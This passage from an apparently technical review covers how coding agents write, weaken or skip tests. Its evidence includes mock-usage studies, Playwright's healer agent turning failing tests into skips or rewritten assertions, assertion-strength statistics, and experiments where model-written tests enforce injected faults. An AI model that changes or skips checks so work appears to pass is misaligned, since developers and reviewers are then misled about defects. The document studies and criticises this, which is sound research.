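Hora and Robbes measured how often agents add mocks. They collected more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories with configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of the others (40,966 of 158,326).

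The difference doesn't show that agents use mocks to hide defects, because the researchers identified mocks by searching the added lines for names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "spy" or "fake". Both tests of `pay` count as adding mocks, although one reveals the sign error and the other misses it. A commit also counts once whether it adds one mock or fifty.

Part of the gap may come from the projects where agents work most, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors to the same repositories. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values and 1 if every value in one group is higher than every value in the other.

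| Repositories | Agents' test commits that add mocks (median) | Others' (median) | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | 0.002 (negligible) |
| 179 with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% | 0.252 (small) |

Some projects ask agents to use mocks. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, tells them to mock external services and use realistic data. In its main repository, 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added mocks, which would look alarming to someone unaware of the instruction. The project browser-use forbids mocks in tests except for the language model, and this seems to work fairly well. Agents made only five commits with mocks there, two of which apparently fell outside the exception.

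Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but worse at checking how components work together. They did not run any of the tests on faulty code, so this remains a hypothesis. A mocked discount does little harm if another test checks the real one, so one way to test the hypothesis would be to put faults into the components that the mocks replace and count how many the suite's other tests detect.

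### Playwright's healer

Test results don't show that a mock has replaced a dependency. Playwright's healer, an agent that repairs failing browser tests, can switch off a failing test in a way that the results do show. Playwright (2025) introduced the healer in version 1.56, along with a planner agent that explores an application and writes a test plan, and a generator agent that turns the plan into tests.

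According to Playwright's documentation, the healer outputs either a passing test or, if it judges that the functionality is broken, a skipped test. Limits on the repair loop can also stop it early. The generator's new tests may contain errors for the healer to correct, so a new test that finds a real bug could reach the repository already skipped, without anyone having seen it fail.

*playwright-test-healer*, the prompt that Microsoft shipped with version 1.60, sets out the steps in more detail:

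1. Run all the tests to find the failing ones.
2. Debug each of them, looking at the page, the browser's console and the network requests.
3. Work out the cause, which may be a changed element, a timing problem, missing data or a change in the application.
4. Edit the test, which can include "fixing assertions and expected values".
5. Run it again, and repeat until it passes.

The healer must not ask the user questions and should "do the most reasonable thing possible to pass the test". If the error persists and the healer is highly confident that the test is correct, it should mark the test as `test.fixme()`, which makes Playwright skip it, and add a comment before the failing step describing what happens instead of the expected behaviour.

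The healer is supposed to skip a test only if it is confident that the test is correct and can't make it pass. If the profile form fails and the healer isn't confident in the test, it may conclude that the application has changed and rewrite the test to expect the error toast. The test would then pass with nothing to mark the defect, which is worse than a skip with a comment.

The post *Fixing Failing Tests Automatically with Playwright's New Healer Agent* describes a demonstration that began with nine failing tests. After the healer ran unattended, 104 tests passed and 3 were marked "fixme". If all three came from the original nine, the healer had repaired six. One repair replaced a text box with a combo box in a test because the application had changed. Another loosened the pattern for a heading.

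The post explains only one of the three skips. A save operation had failed, and the healer found "Failed to fetch" in the browser's console. It marked the test as "fixme" and commented that this was "likely a backend issue". The post praises the healer for documenting the problem instead of hiding it.

There is a good case for that view. The correct assertion is still in the file, the comment describes the failure, and the summary lists three skipped tests. The author evidently read the summary and so knew that saving didn't work.

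The failing save no longer makes the suite fail once the healer has run. The defect is still recorded, but the next developer to open a pull request will see a green mark and will learn about the failure only by looking through the skipped tests or opening the file. The tools listed in the prompt let the healer search and edit files, inspect the browser and run tests, but none of them opens an issue or alerts a developer.

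The healer's diagnosis is also only a guess. "Failed to fetch" usually means that the browser received no usable response. The server may have crashed because of a bug, but it's also possible that nobody had started it or that the test environment had the wrong address. In the last two cases the program was fine, and the healer added a permanent skip for every machine because of a temporary problem on one. The database fixture handles this better because its 12 tests run again as soon as the database is back.

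Playwright's `test.fail()` annotation would have suited the failing save better than `test.fixme()`. According to Playwright's documentation, `test.fixme()` is for tests that are slow or crash, while `test.fail()` still runs the test and reports an error if it passes. With `test.fail()`, the suite would still have passed that day, and the first run after someone repaired the save would have drawn attention to the marker. This works only if the test fails every time. If the server was merely down, `test.fail()` would have raised a false alarm once the server came back, though that would at least have prompted someone to remove the marker.

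An agent that repairs tests can also have narrower permissions. Serafim's *E2E Test Healer* describes one that may update only locators, not assertions or the application's code. If the page contains no plausible replacement for a locator, the agent opens an issue tagged for human review instead of a pull request. If a save fails, it should leave the test failing. The suite then keeps failing until somebody deals with the problem, an inconvenience that Playwright's healer removes.

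### Which markers notice a repair

The annotations for tests that can't pass have similar names, but they differ in whether the test still runs and what happens once the defect is fixed. The table includes Jest, a test framework for JavaScript.

| Annotation | Runs the test? | While the defect exists | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright `test.skip()` | no | skipped, green | skipped, green |
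| Playwright `test.fixme()` | no | skipped, green | skipped, green |
| Playwright `test.fail()` | yes | green | red |
| pytest `skip` | no | skipped, green | skipped, green |
| pytest `xfail` | yes | expected failure, green | unexpected pass, green |
| pytest `xfail(strict=True)` | yes | expected failure, green | red |
| Jest `test.skip` | no | skipped, green | skipped, green |
| Jest `test.failing` | yes | green | red |

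Playwright's `skip` and `fixme` both stop a test from running and differ only in meaning. `skip` is for a test that doesn't apply to some configuration, and `fixme` is for one that is failing. People don't always follow this distinction, and even an example in the documentation skips a test on Firefox with the reason "Still working on it", which describes unfinished work. A count of skips can therefore include known defects as well as tests that don't apply.

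An agent that knows Playwright could easily misjudge how pytest handles expected failures. Playwright's `test.fail()` and Jest's `test.failing` report a failure when the marked test passes, but pytest's `xfail` does so only in strict mode. By default, pytest just counts the unexpected pass in its summary. A project can make strict mode the default by setting `strict_xfail = true`.

Two variants of `xfail` behave more like skips. `xfail(run=False)` reports an expected failure without running the test, which is useful if the test crashes the Python interpreter. Calling `pytest.xfail("known bug")` inside a test ends the test at that line, so the assertions below it never run. Neither variant can detect that the bug has been fixed, but the results still list the test as an expected failure.

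*How and why I use pytest's xfail (2021)* recommends putting the xfail marker on tests for known bugs. An unrelated change sometimes fixes a bug by accident, and developers can notice this when the marked test starts to pass. The project then already has a regression test for the bug.

Like a fault-enforcing test, a strict expected-failure marker makes CI fail when someone repairs the defect. With the fault-enforcing test, the developer sees a message that the test expected 110 and got 90. With the strict marker, the message is that a test passed unexpectedly. That test's assertion already contains the correct value, 90, so the developer deletes the marker and keeps the test.

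A characterization test, which would record the 110 with a comment, can detect a change in the wrong result that the marker would miss. If somebody changes the faulty discount so that it returns 120, the characterization test fails, but the marked test stays green because it was expected to fail. A team restructuring the pricing code may prefer the characterization test, or use both, if it wants even the wrong results to stay the same.

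An expected-failure marker can hide a second defect. A Playwright test marked with `test.fail()` because the Save button is broken will also "fail as expected" if the login page breaks. In pytest, adding `raises=AssertionError` limits the marker to failed assertions, so any other exception counts as an ordinary failure. If a test runs on a list of inputs, pytest can also mark just one of them. In Playwright, the simplest protection is a separate, unmarked test that logs in and opens the profile page.

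### Recording a known defect

Sometimes a team can't repair a defect at once and doesn't want it to block all other work. A strict marker lets the suite pass in the meantime without giving up the correct assertion. For the discount it could look like this:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(
    date.today() < date(2026, 12, 1),
    reason="SHOP-214: discount raises the price. Owner: Ana, pricing.",
    raises=AssertionError,
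    strict=True,
)
def test_ten_percent_discount():
    assert discounted(100, 10) == 90
```

The first argument is a condition, and the marker applies only while it is true. SHOP-214 is the number of an issue in the team's list of known problems. The test can then develop in four ways:

- While the defect remains, pytest reports an expected failure and CI stays green.
- If somebody corrects the sign, the test passes, the strict marker turns CI red, and the developer deletes the marker.
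- If the function starts to crash with some other error, CI turns red because the marker covers only failed assertions.
- If nobody has repaired the discount by 1 December 2026, the condition becomes false and the test fails like any other.

The drawback of an expiry date is that CI will fail that day for everyone, including people whose work has nothing to do with discounts. The reason therefore includes an owner's name, so they know whom to ask. The owner can repair the defect or move the date, but moving it requires a visible edit. A team that finds this too disruptive could have a weekly job list the expired markers instead.

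Playwright's annotations can be conditional too, and Playwright lets a test carry a link to an issue, which appears in the HTML report:

```js
test('saves a new display name', {
  annotation: { type: 'issue', description: 'SHOP-215' },
}, async ({ page }) => {
  test.fail(Date.now() < Date.parse('2026-12-01'),
    'Server returns 500. Owner: accounts team.');
  await saveName(page, 'Samira');
  await expect(page.locator('.toast-success'))
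    .toHaveText('Profile saved');
});
```

A written reason is useful even for an ordinary skip. AM Digital's *Playwright Test Automation Guidelines* require a comment above every such annotation justifying it. An agent should record what it observed in the comment, such as "the server returns 500", and label any explanation as a guess. A comment like "Likely a backend issue" leads the next reader to check the server's code, even if the real cause was that nobody had started the server.

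An expected-failure marker also needs an existing issue. An agent that can't open an issue should give the developer the text for it and leave the test failing until someone has accepted the defect as known. The same applies if the agent can't tell whether the fault is in the program or the test environment, because the marker would then record a defect that nobody has confirmed.

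## How common these weaknesses are in agent-written tests

Studies report different figures for weak or missing checks in agent-written tests, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Banik and colleagues found weak checks, or none, in 80.2% of agents' changes to test files. *Beyond Test Presence* reports that 85.37% of agents' individual assertions were strong. Milanese and colleagues found no check in 6.4% of the complete tests added by pull requests with agent involvement.

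### Changes to test files

Banik and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. Their sample covers 33,596 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code between December 2024 and July 2025, in 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They combined an agent's edits to the same test file within a pull request into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A program searched the lines added in each patch for the assertion patterns of common test frameworks and put the patch in one of eight categories. The examples below apply the categories to the shop.

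| Category | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | weak | `discounted(100, 10)` |
| Existence checks only | weak | `assert result is not None` |
| True-or-false checks only | weak | `assert order.paid` |
| Checks of calls to mocks only | weak | `card.charge.assert_called_once_with(90)` |
| Snapshot comparisons only | weak | the receipt matches a saved copy |
| Comparison with a value | strong | `assert result == 90` |
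| Check of an error, a type or the contents of a list or text | strong | `with pytest.raises(ValueError):` |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | strong | `== 90` and an expected error |

Comparisons with a value made up 11.3% of the patches and combinations of strong checks 5.7%, which leaves 2.8% for the other strong category. Counting mock and snapshot checks as strong would change the weak share by less than one percentage point, so almost all the weak patches contain either no assertion or only existence and true-or-false checks. Two of the researchers labelled 384 patches by hand, and the program's category matched theirs for 86.7% of them.

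Some tests in the weak group do detect defects. For example, the earlier test of `pay` with the real discount function checks only a call to a mocked card, but it catches the sign error.

A bigger problem with the 80.2% is that the program looks only at added lines, and many ordinary edits to an existing test file add no assertion. Here is how it would classify four edits to the shop's tests:

| Edit to an existing test | Effect | Group |
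|---|---|---|
| Correct an import after a file has moved | none | weak |
| Add a price of 200 to a list of inputs | the test checks more | weak |
| Delete `assert discounted(100, 10) == 90` | the test checks nothing | weak |
| Replace the 90 with 110 | the test demands the faulty result | strong |

The weak group therefore includes harmless and even helpful edits as well as bad ones, while the worst edit in the table counts as strong. If an agent adds an assertion in one commit and loosens it in the next, the assertion would also count as strong, because the joined patch still contains the line from the earlier commit.

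A file may already contain assertions that the patch doesn't touch, so Banik and colleagues also report newly created files separately. In those, the share of patches with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The new-file figures are the better measure because the patch contains the whole file. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the sample, so the overall figure depends heavily on that one agent.

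Even the figures for new files probably make the tests look weaker than they are. The researchers excluded data files, snapshots and documentation, but any source file in a folder called `tests` could count as a test file. A new file of helper functions for other tests could therefore be counted as a test file with no assertion. So the 67% doesn't mean that a third of Claude Code's new tests check little.

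Patches also had strong checks less often when the agent was building a feature (18.2%) than when it was fixing a bug (25.6%) or working on tests (24.9%). Banik and colleagues suggest that agents write better checks when testing is an explicit goal. The difference could also arise because these percentages include edits to existing files, and feature work may involve more edits that add no assertion.

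### Individual assertions

*Beyond Test Presence* also uses AIDev but analyses only Python test files, 179,732 from agents and 24,941 from humans. A program parsed each file and classified its assertions by method name, such as `assertEquals` (strong) or `assertIsNone` (weak). The main comparison uses a random sample of the agents' files, equal in number to the human ones.

| | Human files | Agents' files (sample) |
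|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 24,941 | 24,941 |
| Files in which the program found assertions | 1,730 | 4,046 |
| Strong assertions | 88.08% | 85.37% |
| Weak assertions | 11.92% | 14.63% |
| Unclassified assertions | 1.46% | 11.58% |

In each column the strong and weak shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the unclassified assertions. This matters more for agents, which have about eight times as many. If the unclassified figure is a share of all assertions, between 75.5% and 87.1% of the agents' assertions are strong, depending on how many of the unclassified ones are. The range for humans is 86.8% to 88.3%. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 13 percentage points.

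The unclassified group includes a project's own assertion helpers, misspelled names and the bare `assert` statement. The researchers suspect that agents often call assertion methods that don't exist. Some may, but such a test normally stops with an error when it reaches that line, so it would not pass on broken code.

The bare `assert` causes a more serious problem. It is the normal way to write assertions in pytest, and most of the Python examples above use it. The program looks for function calls, but `assert` is a statement, so the program probably misses most of these assertions. This would explain why it found assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. The researchers write that failing to parse pytest-style assertions invalidates a direct comparison between humans and agents. The 88% and 85% mostly describe a minority of files written in the style of unittest,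 Python's built-in test framework.

The paper's finding that neither humans nor agents ever tested a negative number, which it calls a blind spot, also looks like a measurement error. Python's parser represents `-1` as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the constant -1 finds nothing however many tests use it. The same search found that agents used zero as an input more often than humans did (27.7% against 11.2%). That result is more believable, but it doesn't show whether the tests' expected results were right.

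The two studies also disagree about which assertions are strong. *Beyond Test Presence* counts checks of types and list contents as weak, while Banik and colleagues count them as strong. But *Beyond Test Presence* treats `assertTrue(discounted(100, 10))` as strong because the brackets contain a function call. This assertion passes for any price other than zero or a missing value, even 110.

Counting assertions instead of patches changes the result much more than these differences in definition do. Suppose an agent's pull request changes ten test files, each counted as one patch. In eight it only corrects an import, in another it adds 17 exact comparisons, and in the last it adds 3 checks that a value exists. Nine of the ten patches (90%) are weak, yet 17 of the 20 assertions (85%) are strong. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that the pull request's tests would detect a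 defect.

### Agents and developers in the same projects

Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human ones, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories that had at least ten of each. This is a much better human comparison than the one in *Beyond Test Presence*, which doesn't work. Banik and colleagues have no human comparison.

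A pull request counted as agent-supported if one of five agents had left a trace, such as its name on a branch or in a commit's list of co-authors. A developer may have written some of the tests in these pull requests, and some people in the human group may have used an agent that left no trace.

The researchers compared the groups within each repository and adjusted for the size of the change. In a typical repository, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human ones. Without these steps, the figures were nearly equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, because agents did more of their work in repositories that test less. *Beyond Test Presence* pools files from many repositories without such an adjustment, so the small gap it found between humans and agents could also come from differences between projects.

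Agents also did a different mix of testing work. The table gives the results for a typical repository. The ranges cover tests that call the changed code, other tests in the same pull request, and pull requests that change only tests. An odds ratio above 1 means that type of work was more common in agent-supported pull requests.

| Change to tests | Odds ratio | Agent-supported compared with human, per 100 pull requests |
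|---|---|---|
| Add a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modify a test | 0.70 to 0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Delete a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

These results are evidence against the idea that agents routinely delete tests that get in their way. Pinto and colleagues showed that developers were deleting failing tests long before agents existed. Milanese and colleagues found the smallest gap in deletions among tests that call the changed code. They suggest that agents delete tests mainly when the change requires it, although they did not check whether the tested code had been removed.

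A low deletion rate may mean that agents leave obsolete tests in place, not necessarily that they are careful. This would fit Shang and colleagues' finding that agents often miss tests that still pass but no longer check the updated behaviour.

Milanese and colleagues checked whether each new test had an explicit oracle, meaning that its own code contained an assertion, a check of a call to a mock, or a declaration that it expects an exception. Of 130,067 tests added in agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of 266,954 tests in human pull requests. Agents' tests had an oracle more often in all three situations in the table. Part of this difference may arise because the count ignores assertions in helper methods, which human tests call more often (24.8% against 20.6%).

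The 6.4% is so far below the 80.2% mainly because it is a share of complete tests, which leaves out import corrections and helper files. Its criterion is also easier to meet, since a single "is not null" assertion counts as an oracle. Most new tests therefore check something, but they may still be weak or fault-enforcing.

In other respects the tests were very similar. Among tests with at least one assertion, those by agents averaged 2.39 assertions and those by humans 2.36. Milanese and colleagues cite work by Alves and Teixeira (2026) that found the quality of assertions broadly comparable too. In pull requests that changed only tests, however, the agents' tests covered 44.5% of the lines in the classes they ran, against 55.6% for human tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirming.

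All of this describes merged work, and reviewers may have rejected or improved the worst tests beforehand. Some evidence suggests that reviewers prefer stronger tests. In the sample used by Banik and colleagues, the odds of being merged were 1.28 times as high for pull requests with two or more kinds of strong check in a test file as for those with only weak checks, after adjusting for differences such as pull request size and repository popularity. The unadjusted merge rate was lower for the pull requests with strong checks (59.7%, against 72.6%), but these were much larger and came from more popular repositories. If reviewers do favour stronger tests, agents' unreviewed tests are somewhat weaker than the merged ones.

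### Tests run on broken code

Raghavendra and colleagues checked whether agents' tests could detect defective code in 90 test-writing tasks. The tests had to pass on the original code and fail on the do-nothing replacement described earlier. When the stronger models failed this check, the researchers repeatedly found tests that looked thorough but had weak assertions, so they passed on both versions. Agents tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged.

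GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 44.4% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 38.5%. These percentages don't measure how often the assertions were too weak, because an agent also had to cover every case on a list written by experts and describe its tests accurately. The models passed the check with the replaced code more often than they covered the full list. Better models tended to write fewer, more targeted tests, so the number of tests in a pull request is a poor sign of their quality.

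Failing on code that does nothing is also a fairly easy standard to meet. If the shop's faulty discount function did nothing, it would return `None`, and both "is not null" and "equals 110" would fail. Both tests would therefore meet the standard, although neither detects the sign error.

Smaller faults test the agents' tests more strictly. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) analysed recorded runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, 81.5% of the agents' successful patches edited a test file. For 271 of the tasks, the researchers added a total of 1,962 small artificial bugs to the patched code and ran three sets of tests on each bug.

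| Tests | Share of the artificial bugs detected |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |
| Tests added by the agent | 68.1% |
| Existing tests in the same files | 45.6% |

This is a good result for the agents. Their tests missed nearly a third of the bugs, but the benchmark's tests, which decide whether a patch counts as correct, missed almost a quarter. Tests the agents added or strengthened also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. The comparison with the existing tests is less impressive than it looks, because all the bugs were in code the agent had just changed, and the existing tests predate that change.

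The agents' tests detected 73.2% of the bugs in code that the task needed but only 31.2% of the bugs in code that it didn't need. Goel and colleagues identified unneeded code by undoing one block of a patch at a time and checking whether the benchmark's tests still passed. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch were unneeded by this standard, and most of those changed the program's behaviour. If an agent adds behaviour that nobody asked for, a reviewer can't count on the accompanying tests to check it.

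The 68.1% seems to conflict with the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which tests written after faulty code detected only about 14% of the faults. The two studies used different programs and models, but they also introduced the faults at different points. Goel and colleagues studied only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and added the bugs afterwards. An agent that copied its expected values from the code would mostly have copied correct ones, and its tests would then detect later changes, as regression tests should. In the other experiment, the code was already faulty when the model wrote the tests, so the model could treat the faulty result as correct. An agent's tests can therefore be good at detecting bugs added to working code later, but poor at detecting bugs that were already there when the tests were written.

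The artificial bugs also can't show what a test misses when it never tries the relevant input. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,262 performance fixes, changes meant to make a program faster or less demanding, by six agents. The agents changed tests in 37% of them. The researchers then ran 30 merged fixes that included a test change. Without any test failing, 14 of these changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and a different result isn't always wrong, but a performance fix isn't normally supposed to change results.

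Only 11% of the fixes came with a test or benchmark of performance. In one that did, Devin reportedly cut the time the scheduling application Cal.com takes to calculate free appointments from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Devin's test required the calculation to finish within 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. Timing varies between machines, so the test needs some tolerance. With either limit, the test would catch a return to 6 seconds, but it would still pass if the calculation took ten times the reported 70 milliseconds.

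Maintainers accepted fixes with tests no more often than fixes without them, according to Qi and colleagues. This sample therefore shows no sign that reviewers treated the presence of a test as evidence that the fix worked.

### Edits that remove or weaken a check

Besides writing weak new tests, an agent can weaken an existing test that used to catch something. Milanese and colleagues come closest to measuring this second problem. They counted how many of the existing tests modified by merged pull requests had an explicit oracle before the change and none after it.

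| | Agent-supported | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests modified | 57,858 | 336,752 |
| Lost their oracle | 458 (0.79%) | 1,658 (0.49%) |

The higher percentage for agents may not mean much, because the losses are concentrated in a few projects. The researchers estimate from their model that, in a typical repository, agent-supported pull requests remove oracles much less often than human ones. But they also estimate that agent-supported pull requests remove them more often in 22% of repositories, and in seven of these the difference is clear. The researchers also didn't inspect the 458 tests, some of which may only have had their assertions moved into a helper method. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

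The count also leaves out most of the edits described in earlier sections, because a test still has an oracle after an agent changes 90 to 110, replaces the exact comparison with "is not null", or marks the whole test as skipped. Deleted tests are left out too, because they aren't modified tests.

Milanese and colleagues recorded how often modified tests gained or lost assertions. In a typical repository, agent-supported pull requests added at least one assertion to 23.5% of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6% for human ones, and both groups removed one in about 14%. A rewritten assertion counts as one removed and one added, so changing a correct expected value of 90 to a wrong 110 is counted the same way as the reverse. The researchers note that they did not measure whether an edit made a test stricter or looser.

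The studies of real projects in this section show that agents write many weak checks, but not how often an agent sees a real failure and knowingly accepts it. A merged pull request usually contains the final version of a test, not the failed run that came before it. For example, if a diff changes an expected price from 90 to 110, it doesn't show whether the agent copied the new value from a failed test or updated it because the shop had changed its prices. The cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* don't measure how often this happens in real projects either, because they come from deliberately impossible tasks.

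Measuring how common this is would require, for each edited test, the agent's transcript to show that the test failed before the edit, both versions of the test, and a correct version of the program to run them on. If the old test passes on the correct program and the new one accepts the faulty result, the agent has hidden a real failure. Goel and colleagues already had transcripts and correct programs for thousands of runs, but they kept only the runs that ended in a successful patch. The unsuccessful runs would be more useful, because in those runs the program was still broken when the agent stopped.

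## What happens to a defect after a test accepts it

When a project merges a test that accepts a defect, CI runs it on every later change, and the test passes every time. The defect can remain until another test catches it, somebody rewrites the code or a user complains. Charoosaei and colleagues studied how long such tests last by following them through the histories of three open-source Python libraries: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (IBM's framework for quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

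### Faults injected into real pull requests

The researchers chose 145 merged pull requests whose changes the existing tests didn't fully cover, 50 each from SciPy and Qiskit and 45 from pandas. They treated the merged code as correct and then took these steps:

1. A program made small changes to the functions in each pull request, one at a time, such as swapping a plus for a minus or altering a constant. This gave 60,780 faulty versions.
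2. The researchers ran the project's own tests on each version and dropped every fault that these tests caught, since CI would have stopped it.
3. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, for a test that passes on the correct code and fails on the faulty code. If it found none in eight attempts, they dropped the fault, because some changes to code make no difference to what it does.
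4. For each remaining fault, the same model wrote a regression test from the faulty code. It also saw the difference from the code before the pull request, but not the correct version. It could run its test and revise it, for up to six turns.
5. The researchers ran the final test on both versions and put it in one of the four classes.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | 21,240 | 19,534 | 20,006 |
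| Missed by the project's tests | 8,512 | 8,344 | 14,679 |
| Missed, but some test can detect them | 3,483 | 3,446 | 10,609 |
| With a generated test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| Fault-revealing | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| Weak | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| Invalid | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |

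There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because they vary a lot between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But in all three projects, the interval for fault-enforcing tests is entirely above the interval for fault-revealing tests.

The table includes tests that still failed after the sixth turn, which an ordinary generator would discard. Without them, the share of tests that enforce the fault rises to 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas, and all the others are weak.

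These percentages apply only to pull requests that contain a fault the project's tests miss. They don't mean that one in ten of all generated tests is wrong, because a test of correct code has no fault to enforce. The researchers could run the projects' tests on 56,165 injected faults, and about 4% of those faults ended up with a fault-enforcing test. But at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests, so the problem wasn't confined to a few unusual changes.

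Real faults could give different results. An injected fault is usually a single wrong symbol or number, while a real one may come from a misunderstood requirement or a forgotten case. Charoosaei and colleagues inspected the fault-revealing tests by hand and found that many concerned obvious, unrealistic faults, so the fault-revealing share is probably too high. The direction of any change in the fault-enforcing share is harder to predict. A model might repeat a programmer's misunderstanding in the test, but the test might also omit the forgotten case, which would make it weak.

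The study tested only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might recognise more faults, or it might follow the faulty code more closely, as GPT-5-mini did when it judged assertions in the experiment described earlier. All three libraries are mature and widely used, but their tests differ in strength. SciPy's tests caught 59% of the injected faults they were run on, while pandas's tests caught only 16%. Nobody reviewed the generated tests. A developer who compared the expected values with the documentation would have rejected some of them, so the figures apply to tests before review.

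### Tests that expect an error

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expect an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. A fault often makes a function crash, and a model that encounters the crash can write a test that passes only if the function raises an error.

One example comes from SciPy pull request 20284, which SciPy's release notes list as an extension of a correlation function to more kinds of array. The injected fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, a routine that searches for the best value of some parameter. Several numerical functions let the caller supply one. SciPy's *boxcox_normmax*, for instance, uses its own default search if the caller supplies none. A simplified function of this kind might look like this:

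```python
def best_parameter(data, optimizer=None):
    if optimizer is None:
        optimizer = default_search
    return optimizer(data)
```

The fault turns `is None` into `is not None`. A caller who supplies no optimizer now gets no default either, so the last line tries to call `None` and Python raises a `TypeError`. A test like the one in the study would then be:

```python
def test_call_without_optimizer():
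    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        best_parameter([1, 2, 3])
```

Anyone who knows the function can see that the test is absurd, because it requires the simplest possible call to fail. To other readers, it looks like a routine check that the function rejects incomplete input. The fault also makes the function silently discard any optimizer the caller supplies and use the default instead, which the test doesn't check.

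When a developer corrects the condition, the call succeeds and the test fails, because pytest expected the call to raise an error. The developer could easily take the failure message to mean that the correction removed a safety check.

Even excluding tests that expect an exception, there were 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. Most of these fault-enforcing tests had a wrong value in an ordinary assertion.

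### The same tests months later

The researchers then took the 2,480 fault-enforcing tests that had at least one later pull request. They put each fault and its test into the project as it stood after each later pull request, up to a maximum of 49, and ran the test with and without the fault. They followed the median test for four to nine months, depending on the project.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
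|---|---|---|---|
| Tests followed | 587 | 279 | 1,614 |
| Still accepted the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Developers had rewritten the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| Generated tests came to detect the fault | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| A developer's test caught the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The last row overlaps with the others, because the generated test can go on accepting a fault after a developer's test has caught it.

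The high survival rates partly follow from the method. A test's expected value changes only if somebody edits it, which nobody could do in this experiment, and the researchers put the fault back at every step. The experiment also shows that changes elsewhere in the project almost never disturb such a test. The only exceptions were seven faults in pandas, and crashes revealed most of these. Five of them had replaced the name of a software package in a list with an empty string. A later pull request made a function import every package on that list, and the function failed on the empty name.

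Rewriting removed between 9% and 17% of the faults, but these figures may be too high because Charoosaei and colleagues assume that a fault disappears when developers rewrite the code around it. In a real project, a developer who rewrote the shop's discount function would run the test suite, and the "equals 110" test would fail unless the new version also added the discount to the price. The developer might then reproduce the fault to make the test pass.

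The projects' tests missed all these faults at the start, so they could catch one only after the tests or the code changed. They eventually caught more than a third of the faults in SciPy, but fewer than one in twelve in Qiskit and pandas. Developers wrote those tests for code without these faults. If a fault had really been there, a developer adding a new test would have seen it fail, and might have found the fault or changed the expected value to match the faulty result. The experiment also leaves out user complaints, which expose many defects that no test catches. It therefore measures how well later tests would expose an accepted fault, but not how long the fault would survive in use.

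### Many accepted faults at once

A project that merges one fault with a test enforcing it may merge others. The researchers simulated 246 project histories to see whether the faults would expose each other. Each history began with one faulty pull request and its fault-enforcing test. At every later pull request, the researchers added another randomly chosen fault and its test, if a suitable one was available, and reran every test with all the faults in place.

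The longest histories reached 21 to 24 faults at once. Other faults caused a test to stop accepting its own fault in only 55 of 44,974 test runs, and 44 of those 55 came from two histories with the same starting point. When the histories ended, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them.

The projects' own tests caught 30% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. For another 20% to 27%, a developer's test failed only when all the faults were present together, so the researchers couldn't tell which fault caused the failure. Counting these as caught would raise the totals to 57%, 34% and 41%. A developer would at least see a test fail, though finding the cause among a dozen faults could take a while.

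Charoosaei and colleagues call this a "deliberately adverse stress test". They added faults as often as they could, paired each one with a test that enforced it, and nobody repaired any of them. Most pull requests in a real project are presumably sound, so the total of 24 faults is not a forecast for one. The rules also allowed only one fault per file, which separated faults that might otherwise have conflicted. The result still removes one reason for optimism, because a growing number of defects doesn't make the tests that accept them fail.

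### When somebody repairs the defect

Suppose an agent's pull request adds the sign error to the shop's code along with the "equals 110" test. CI passes, and the reviewer merges both.

A reviewer's confidence in a passing test suite is understandable, but little evidence supports it. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026), published on a site about test management, describes a trial in which an agent wrote test suites for software with planted bugs. The evaluators couldn't tell which suite was stronger from the number of tests, the quality of the code or a passing run. They found out by running both suites on versions they knew were broken.

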